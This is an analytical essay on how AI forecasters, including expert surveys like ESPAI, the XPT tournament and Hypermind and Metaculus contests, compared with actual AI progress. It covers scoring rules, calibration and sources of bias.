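# How AI forecasters have handled outcomes their own community considered implausible

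## What does it mean for a field to consider an outcome implausible?

AI forecasting is the practice of attaching dates or probabilities to things that AI systems might do, such as winning a mathematics competition or replacing truck drivers. Over the past decade, many researchers, tournament players and AI companies have written down numerical forecasts that anyone can check later. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, and some outcomes that forecasters rated very unlikely have happened. Researchers may have avoided taking certain outcomes seriously because colleagues would have laughed, or forecasters may simply have misjudged how fast a trend was moving. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what "implausible" meant to the people concerned and how often even a competent forecaster should be surprised.

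### Who makes the forecasts

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts started in 2016. It drew 352 respondents that year, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the 2023 round, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% took part. The organisers pay respondents because payment raises the response rate, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which mentions a sum of $50. Respondents earn nothing extra if their answers turn out to be right.

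In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), half the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The organisers then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that its respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

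Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy. The most relevant one here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of domain experts, who specialised in the subject of a question, and superforecasters, who had top records in earlier, mostly geopolitical tournaments. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Many of its questions concern 2050 or 2100, which is too long for organisers to wait before paying rewards. The institute therefore also tried bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts, which its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents as an experiment. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential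 Risk*, called tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of extreme risks, partly because feedback is slow.

Even with quick feedback, the prize has to reward honest probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) draws on football prediction contests in the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, the players in second and third place have a reason to abandon their honest probabilities near the end and make bolder predictions.

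Online platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold work like permanent tournaments. Anyone can join, and a scoring rule or a market rewards accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists some ways these rewards can fail. A market bet on a distant event ties up money for years. Somebody with a stake in an AI company may also care more about moving the price than about being right, and moving the price is cheap when few people trade.

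Company predictions come from executives, official documents and sometimes staff. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Usually nobody scores such statements. Companies also back their predictions with money, and Sarma and colleagues treat more than $300 billion a year of infrastructure spending by large technology firms as an implicit forecast. They acknowledge that this is circular, since the firms with the boldest predictions are often the biggest investors, and that a firm might spend heavily only because it fears a competitor. Opinion inside a company can also differ widely from opinion outside. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with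 39% of US adults.

### Improbable or unthinkable

People use "implausible" for two different things.

An outcome is improbable to a forecaster who gives it a low probability. XPT superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Both forecasts count as misses, defined here as cases where an outcome happened although the forecaster gave it under 10%, or came far earlier or later than the forecast range allowed. But nobody had to be brave to discuss this outcome. The organisers wrote a question about it, and participants answered with probabilities that are now public.

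An outcome is socially unthinkable if people in a field ridicule those who predict it, or avoid the subject, before anyone knows the answer. Human-level and superhuman machine intelligence was socially unthinkable in parts of academia in the early 2010s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, begins with the observation that some people worried about such systems arriving within decades, while in other quarters the subject was "ignored or considered science fiction". This is thin evidence because Müller and Bostrom were giving their impression of their surroundings and did not count anything, but it is useful because it is early.

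The same survey also shows that an outcome can be treated as a joke in one setting and given a respectable estimate in another. The experts who filled in the questionnaire expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than 30 years. We therefore can't assume that people who laugh at an outcome would privately give it a low number, or that a low number means anyone was laughing.

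Evidence that a field considered an outcome unthinkable has to come from before the outcome. A published remark mocking the prediction would be enough, as would a referee's report that rejected a paper for raising the subject, or an anonymous survey in which researchers expected something they believed their colleagues dismissed. Interviews conducted after the event are much weaker evidence.

A missing question is harder to interpret. If a long questionnaire asks about similar outcomes but skips one, the reason might be embarrassment, or the organisers may have failed to find workable resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding how a question came out. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform cannot cleanly settle "reaching AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people). Platforms have to substitute a narrower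 target that somebody can verify. That difficulty alone keeps many large, respectable ideas from becoming questions.

### Scoring a forecast that went wrong

For outcomes that did get a number, two scoring rules are standard. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". The logarithmic score ignores everything except the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result, and takes the negative of its natural logarithm. Lower is better on both. If an event happens and the forecaster gave it probability *p*, the scores are:

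- Brier: (1 − *p*)²
- Logarithmic: −ln *p*

A person who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. Metaculus cited a score of 0.207 when it defended its record on yes-or-no AI questions against the charge that it was near chance.

Here are the two Olympiad forecasts, with two imaginary and more confident ones below them.

| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
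|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (domain experts) | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% (imaginary) | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% (imaginary) | 1 | infinite |

On the Brier scale, the superforecasters did somewhat worse than the experts, and the person who said 0.1% did hardly any worse than the superforecasters. The Brier penalty depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so when an event happens, having forecast zero instead of 2.3% adds little to the penalty. The logarithmic penalty depends on the ratio between probabilities, so each halving of the forecast adds another 0.69, without limit. MacKay compares a forecaster who says zero and is wrong to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet.

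The Brier and logarithmic rules are both "proper", so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. They differ in how much they penalize errors. If an event's true chance is 50% and a forecaster says 41%, the expected penalty is 0.0081 under the Brier rule and about 0.016 under the logarithmic rule. If the true chance is 10% and the forecaster says 1%, the error is still nine percentage points and the Brier penalty is still 0.0081, but the logarithmic penalty is about 0.144, roughly nine times as large as before.

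Which scoring rule is better depends on what one cares about. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. The score therefore suits outcomes a field considers implausible. But a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

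A score on a single event can't show that a forecaster was wrong, though, because outcomes with a 2.3% chance do happen, about once in 43 tries. Checking calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such outcomes happen, takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives a hundred outcomes a 5% chance each and five happen, calibration is perfect and the average Brier score is 0.0475. If fifteen happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low by a factor of three, and the average score rises to 0.1375.

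Most of that rise has nothing to do with calibration. MacKay describes the standard way to split an average Brier score into three parts. The first depends only on how often the events happened, the second rewards separating likely events from unlikely ones, and the third penalises poor calibration. In the example with fifteen events, the first part is 0.1275, the second is zero because every forecast was the same, and the threefold error adds only 0.01. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about rare events with little effect on the Brier score. MacKay also warns that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different sets of events. For outcomes that people considered very unlikely, simple counts are often more informative.

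### How many surprises should there be?

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 5% chance to each of twenty independent outcomes. On average one will happen, and the chance that at least one happens is about 64%. The chance of four or more is only about 1.6%, so a reviewer who found four would have decent grounds for saying that the forecaster's numbers were too low.

AI outcomes are correlated. Researchers test the same few models, trained on the same kinds of chips with similar methods, on both mathematics and coding, so an advance that improves one result tends to improve many.

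Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress is generally fast, in which case each of the twenty outcomes has a 32% chance, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. Every outcome still has a 5% chance overall, and the average number of surprises is still one. But the chance of four or more surprises is about 9%, nearly six times what it would be if the outcomes were independent, and the chance of none rises from 36% to 60%. Correlation therefore makes both a cluster of misses and a clean record weaker evidence of how good the forecasts were.

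In the XPT, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks (fixed tests for AI systems), and 2.3% to the Olympiad result. All four things happened. If they were independent, the forecasts implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would make the forecasts look very poor. If they were as closely linked as the forecasts permit, the chance was 2.3%. The actual probability is somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. It would be reasonable to conclude that superforecasters underestimated AI progress in that period, but a mistake to treat the four outcomes as separate pieces of evidence about their judgement.

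### Counting the cases nobody remembers

Stories about predictions that experts laughed at and that came true are easy to collect. The stories may all be accurate and still not show whether the experts' ridicule was a bad guide, because they leave out the ridiculed predictions that failed and the predictions that experts took seriously.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **The field dismissed it** | The famous surprises | Dismissal was right |
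| **The field expected it** | The forecast was right | The disappointments |

A fair review has to include both outcomes the field dismissed and outcomes it expected, and in each group both those that happened and those that did not. The XPT has examples of all four, if a low probability counts as dismissal. The Olympiad result was dismissed but happened. Many other unlikely events did not happen, enough to help a rule of "nothing will change" match or beat individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Some slow trends continued as expected. Green hydrogen did not become as cheap as expected. The median superforecaster predicted that it would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

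How many dismissed outcomes happened is only meaningful alongside how many didn't. A reviewer might find ten that happened. If the field had dismissed 200 outcomes and would have given each a 5% chance, ten is the expected number. If it had dismissed only 40 at the same 5%, the expected number is two, and something went wrong.

Even then, the social explanation also requires that mocked outcomes happened more often than outcomes that forecasters gave the same low probability without mockery. If both groups happened 15% of the time when forecasters said 5%, the forecasters were too confident about both, and ridicule doesn't explain the error. This test is hard to apply because outcomes that never became forecasting questions have no probability attached, and anyone tallying AI surprises has to account for that gap.

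Memory makes the counting less reliable. Hindsight bias leads people who know how something turned out to recall having thought it more likely than they did. A researcher who would have given an outcome a 3% chance in 2021 may sincerely remember giving it "maybe one in five", which makes the forecast look less wrong. People also remember selectively. They like to repeat the story of a scorned prediction that came true, often exaggerating the scorn more each time, but have little reason to bring up one that failed. So their recollections can understate how wrong the forecasts were while overstating how much mockery there was. A reviewer can guard against both problems by choosing outcomes with a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as including every question in a given survey, and by accepting only forecasts and insults with a date on them.

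## What did surveys of AI researchers expect, and what happened?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the best place to start comparing researchers' forecasts with what happened, because its organisers wrote most of the questions in 2016 and have repeated them since. A reviewer who works through that list can't pick only the famous surprises.

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round ran from June to early August and went to a random half of those authors, and 17% of those invited replied. For the October 2023 round the organisers added four more venues and wrote to every author whose address they could find. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2016, according to AI Impacts. A fourth round followed in December 2024, and its results came out in 2026.

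Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, each person estimated dates for four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. They were asked when a task would become "feasible", which Grace and colleagues define as the point at which one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to. Respondents are told to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

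### From 250 opinions to one date

The organisers fit a curve to each person's three answers, using a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. The published date is the year in which the average of everyone's curves reaches 50%, which is not the same as the middle respondent's answer.

The difference matters when people disagree strongly. Suppose four of ten respondents are sure a task will take less than ten years, and six are sure it will take more than fifty. The average curve rises to 40% in the first decade and stays there until year fifty, so the published date is over fifty years away. If only two of the six change their minds and join the four, the curve reaches 60% within the decade, and the published date falls by more than forty years.

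AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* judges that taking a median across the curves instead would change the numbers a lot, but expresses very low confidence that it would be an improvement. Using a more flexible type of curve makes almost no difference.

### Ten milestones

The table shows when the averaged curve reached 50% for ten milestones. "By" means that it got there in that year or earlier.

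| Milestone | 2016 round | 2023 round | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2024 | 2025 | Met by 2023, arguably in 2022 |
| Write a high-grade high-school history essay | 2026 | by 2028 | Met in late 2022 or early 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with web access | 2026 | by 2028 | Met in early 2023 on a generous reading |
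| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's new work | 2027 | by 2028 | Disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2022 | by 2028 | Not met by 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | by 2033 | Not met by 2022 |
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch | not asked | by 2028 | Met by 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source code | not asked | by 2033 | Met by 2025 |
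| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | by 2033 | Disputed |
| Do everything a truck driver does, better and more cheaply | 2027 | about 2035 | Not met |

Milestones in language and programming came earlier than respondents expected, while those in games and robotics came later. Ajeya Cotra found the same pattern in a 2023 review of the first two survey rounds on Planned Obsolescence, her blog with Kelsey Piper. She called the 2016 answers "reasonably well-calibrated", with errors in both directions. She judged the 2022 answers less accurate because respondents expected the essay and open-ended question milestones to take years, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached them within months.

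The later survey did worse, which is odd because the 2022 respondents had seen six more years of progress, including the first large language models. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 round, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. Researchers moved their date for simple Python code from 2024 in the first round to 2027 in the second, shortly before AI systems could plainly do the task, and then back to 2025 in the third. Perhaps the slow progress in games and robotics had persuaded people that the 2016 dates were generally too early, though no round asked respondents for their reasoning on this point.

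The essay milestone's early arrival was not a miss for the 2016 survey, because a task given an even chance by 2026 can easily happen in 2022 or 2023. The 2022 forecast for Python code is harder to classify. If the yearly chance of success is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after five years, the chance is 13% in the first year and about 6% in the first five or six months. ChatGPT, which wrote such code on request, appeared between five and six months after the 2022 survey opened. The forecast was therefore probably a miss under the 10% rule if ChatGPT was the first system to meet the milestone, but probably not if a strict judge would wait for a better system in late 2023.

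### Who decides that a milestone has been met?

Cotra's review judges what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do without a formal score or a panel of judges, and some of its judgements are debatable. The full wording of the question-answering milestone requires a system to do better than an expert on the topic who can search the internet. The first version of ChatGPT was very good at sounding like an expert, but it had no web access and regularly made things up, so a strict judge would have waited for a later system before counting the milestone as met. The essay milestone is easier to judge because it requires only high grades and a pass from plagiarism detectors.

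Whether the StarCraft milestone was met early or late depends on a detail in its wording. In 2019 AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, beat professional players, but it received the state of the game through a special interface, and the milestone specifies video of the screen. The milestone was arguably met three years early if strategic skill is what matters, but late if the wording is taken literally. Similarly, robots folded clothes in company demonstrations from 2024 onwards, but more slowly than a shop employee would.

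The definition of "feasible" also makes these forecasts hard to check, because it concerns what a lab *could* do, even if no lab tries. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at the mobile game Angry Birds within about three years. In 2023 they still placed it in the future, although it was among the earliest tasks on the list. A leading lab could probably have done it with a year of work, but the big labs seem to have lost interest in Angry Birds and moved their people to language models. If so, some of the late milestones in games reflect what labs chose to work on, and the respondents may have been right about what was feasible.

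The organisers also kept every old task in the questionnaire, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. In October 2023, nearly a year after students had started handing in essays written by ChatGPT, the essay task still had the second-earliest date of the 39 tasks, behind only Python code. Dates like that are hardly forecasts, because they mostly measure how many respondents thought the existing systems weren't good enough yet.

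### The thirteen-year revision

The survey's most quoted number is the forecast date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date moved only from 2061 in the first round to 2060 in the second, six years later. (The first report of the second round, by AI Impacts (2022), gave 2059, before the organisers cleaned the data differently.) It had moved to 2047 by October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI.

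| Chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Neither random variation nor the wider pool of respondents explains the change. Grace and colleagues tested the half of respondents who had supplied years for fixed probabilities, and got a p-value of 0.0001. In 2023, people who had published at the two original conferences and people who had published only at the new ones gave dates only about three months apart.

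The thirteen-year shift in the 50% date, from 2060 to 2047, reflects a moderate change in probability, because the average curve is fairly flat in the middle of the century. The 2022 curve gave 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the real curve probably ran somewhat above it. Researchers therefore went from roughly a one-in-three chance by 2047 to an even chance. That is a substantial update, but people who had just watched GPT-4 pass professional exams could reasonably make it.

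The earlier answers still look fragile, mainly because the format of the question mattered so much. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability put an even chance 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The organisers assigned the formats at random, so differences between the respondents don't explain this 17-year gap, which is bigger than the whole revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The difference between the "every task" and "every occupation" questions is larger still. The revision was real, because even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, but the "2060" reported in 2022 was far from a precise professional estimate.

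Researchers also changed their minds much less about specific tasks. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant change for only seven. The largest was for writing a best-selling novel, which respondents expected about six years sooner. Forecasts for laundry, LEGO assembly and truck driving hardly changed. Some of this is unavoidable, since a task that people expect within eight years can't move thirteen years earlier, and each task had far fewer answers than the headline question. Even so, machines can't do every task until they can fold laundry and drive trucks. Respondents seem to have been reporting a general feeling about the pace of AI, which had changed a lot, without working out what it implied for each task.

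One set of questions suggests that researchers weren't extrapolating from their own experience. The organisers asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If five years of work had covered a quarter of the distance, the whole distance would take twenty years at the same speed. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, whereas the median answer to the direct question about high-level machine intelligence was 24. The projection assumes constant speed, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, against 17% who said the first half. Grace and colleagues warn that nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything, so the two numbers need not match. Still, the gap fits a simple explanation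 for underestimates, which is that people saw the trend and then forecast something slower.

Expert forecasts did not move steadily closer to the present between 2012 and 2023. Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Their definition was easier to meet, since it required only machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human. The 2023 researchers, who gave a 50% chance by 2047, therefore expected a harder achievement by about the same time.

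### Did people answer carelessly?

AI Impacts told respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the questionnaire would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would reach human level.

In the 2023 survey, 206 people gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one, which can't be right because anything feasible by 2033 is also feasible by 2043. The organisers excluded the 555 answers with this error, about 3% of the total. They also excluded incomplete answers, non-numerical answers and a few other suspicious ones, which brought the exclusions to about 8%, a tolerable share for an online survey. They had tested questions on AI researchers beforehand, asking them to think aloud as they answered.

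Carelessness of this sort adds noise, and averaging hundreds of answers removes much of it. But carelessness doesn't explain why the errors about language all pointed the same way. XPT participants had months to think and argue, and they also underestimated language models. The format effect is a better reason to worry about shallow answers. If the number of years a person predicts doubles depending on whether the survey supplies the year or the probability, that person probably didn't have a firm date in mind. Averaging can't fix this because the format pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

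### Would the other 85% have said something different?

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for this type of survey. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median rate of 26% and suggested about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

The organisers' invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people couldn't easily decide to take part because of their views on risk. They also decided to pay everybody, after a trial in which they offered money to only one of two random groups of 1,003 people, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Of the people who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, compared with 73% in 2022.

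Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, but citation counts had no significant effect on the forecasts. People who had studied in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. Their lower response rate matters most for the dates, because they expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than everyone else. They made up roughly 39% of the people who answered that question, and equal response rates would have raised this to about 46%. Correcting for this would probably make the headline date less than a year earlier.

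These checks cover only what an outsider can look up, so they can't rule out that people who declined had different opinions from colleagues with the same job, degree and citation count. The shortage of industry researchers is the most concerning gap, because some of them worked at the companies building the next models and may have known in summer 2022 what was coming.

Sarma and colleagues raise a different possibility, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This might help explain why the predicted dates for StarCraft and laundry were too early. It can't explain why progress in language came sooner than respondents expected, because if so, the researchers who didn't respond would have expected essay writing and question answering to take even longer.

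## How did forecasting tournaments begun before ChatGPT turn out?

Forecasters in the tournaments that began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks. On other questions about technology, they greatly overestimated progress. They made these errors even though tournament forecasters, unlike people who fill in a 15-minute survey, can take weeks over a question, and many of them have practised giving probabilities.

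### A 43-point jump in one day

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, without multiple-choice answers. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, up to postgraduate level. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in short videos and classify pictures altered to fool it.

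Between 60 and 70 people took part. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both their central forecasts and their 90% ranges.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The MATH forecast was the worst. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% within the year, according to Planned Obsolescence. Their central forecast for 2025 was 52%, and AI systems came within two points of that in 2022. MATH and MMLU both count as misses under the 10% rule because their results were above the forecasters' 90% ranges, which normally means a chance of about 5% or less.

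The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But their forecast for June 2023 was only 21%, so they would have been far too low a year later. The MMLU miss didn't depend on a single day, because DeepMind's Chinchilla model had reached the final MMLU score three months earlier.

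Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, also seems to have underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid them about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score, and Minerva's 2022 score was already at roughly the 75th percentile of their forecast. The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. Samotsvety was better paid and used a tool without that limit, so these two problems probably don't fully explain the low forecasts.

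Extrapolating the trend would not have helped much either. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark in early 2021, reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. It was right about the algorithms. Minerva was a large language model with extra training on mathematical text, which wrote out its reasoning step by step and took a majority vote over many attempts at each problem. Forecasters had only a couple of early scores, which gave no hint of what combining these techniques would achieve.

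It is less clear how AI researchers would have done. Sarma and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. For the first year, however, the evidence about experts consists of Steinhardt's own surprise that the crowd expected more than 50% by 2025, and what he had heard in informal conversations. He also recalled somebody calling MATH a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do. Such dismissals would make an outcome socially unthinkable, but this was one remark, and Steinhardt reported it only after Minerva's result.

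### Trying again in 2022

In July 2022, two and a half weeks after the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that he did much better this time. The best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast. He had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, slightly above his median, at the 66th percentile of his distribution.

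In his written reasoning for MATH, he estimated each possible source of improvement separately. Better ways of combining a model's many answers might add 8 points, or at most 25. More mathematical training text might add 5, and better step-by-step prompts 3 to 5, or at most 10. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. He had forgotten that bigger models usually also train on more data, and that a new model might be worse in some respect. The next record-holder, for example, had less mathematical training text than Minerva. His forecast distribution was wide enough to allow for both oversights.

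The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had four more weeks and could read Steinhardt's reasoning, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had publicly criticised their median of 72.5%, pointing out that developers could probably reach 74.2% by combining the strengths of two existing models. He judged that Hypermind did better than he had on MATH, though, because its range was narrower and still contained the result. Two questions are far too few to rank the forecasters, and Steinhardt was assessing his own forecasts.

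### Errors that cancelled out

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, had commissioned a much larger set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The set had 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked up the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's last forecast before the question closed. Across all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly over the percentiles, as they should be if a crowd has no bias.

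Prieto separated the questions by subject and found that the crowd had underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks but overestimated the growth in computing power and in the number of new machine-learning papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that difference. If forecasters had simply been embarrassed to sound excited about AI, their forecasts would probably have been too low on every subject.

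The largest misses concerned computing, economic measures, and benchmarks for text and images. Prieto found no common cause and didn't think any of them were close. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and 50th. Graphics processors became much more expensive, which explains the biggest computing misses. Prices probably rose because the pandemic disrupted supply while cryptocurrency miners were buying more processors.

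Some of these questions also had little to do with AI progress. Several tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the paper counts covered only about six months, so conference deadlines may have affected them more than the growth of the field did. The evidence that forecasters overestimated some aspects of AI is therefore weaker than the evidence that they underestimated benchmark results. Prieto was about 80% confident that the benchmark bias was real, and expected forecasters to have corrected some of it since.

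The forecasts weren't very informative overall. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score on which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the whole range earns zero. The AI questions averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. This means the crowd typically put about 1.6 times as much probability on the true answer as an even spread would have, compared with 4.5 times for all numerical questions. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual for the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread, and he warned against reading that as a poor result, since even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice does so only two-thirds of the time.

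### What the XPT expected of language models

The XPT closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Over four months and four stages, its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued with teammates and revised their numbers, and each team summarized its members' reasons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Three of these were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

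| Probability given to the actual result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

By the 10% rule, superforecasters missed on MATH and MMLU, while domain experts didn't miss on any of the three benchmarks. Including the Olympiad question, which surprised both groups, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The experts did clearly better, but this result may depend on very few people. Hadshar (2023) notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five to seven AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about the cost of computing and training, and only nine gave a date for advanced AI.

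Some superforecasters seem to have been working from old information. In the first stage, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%. Minerva had already reached 50% around the time they submitted those forecasts, so they were giving only about a 5% chance to a gain of more than five points in two years. Steinhardt thinks they failed to take Minerva into account, perhaps because they ran out of time, and that some of the experts may have heard about it sooner. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage but still underestimated progress. One participant had cited the Hypermind results and written, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress".

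In a comment on Steinhardt's review, someone who had taken part in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Keeping such results confidential makes a crowd's forecast worse even if nobody in it is afraid of ridicule.

### The price of a training run

The participants also forecast the computing cost of the largest single AI experiment. Superforecasters expected $35 million by the end of 2024, while experts, including those from outside AI, expected $60 million. For 2030, the two groups forecast only around $100 million to $180 million.

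The forecast for 2024 may have been out of date when the tournament closed. The research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI had spent $40 million to $50 million on training GPT-4 by August 2022. Hadshar (2023) points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* that if the upper figure is right, the superforecasters' number was already substantially too low in October. But OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, and outsiders could not easily have known its cost.

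Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so checking the forecasts for later years also requires outside estimates. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, cost about $191 million. That is more than three times the experts' forecast for 2024, and about as much as either group expected anyone to spend in 2030.

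The teams' written reasons are unusually useful because they date from before the outcome. Hadshar quotes many of them:

- Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years.
- Meta, Google and other large companies were cutting their budgets.
- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models.
- DeepMind's work on Chinchilla suggested that developers would run short of text before they ran short of computing power. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.
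- A single experiment shouldn't run for more than a few months, which limits how much anyone can spend on it.

One team wondered whether the recent spending was "just researchers showing off" and companies would soon come to their senses, which sounds dismissive. The rest is ordinary reasoning about budgets and bottlenecks. Forecasters on the other side also made ordinary arguments. They expected rich competitors to keep spending as AI earned more money, and thought a government might fund something on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

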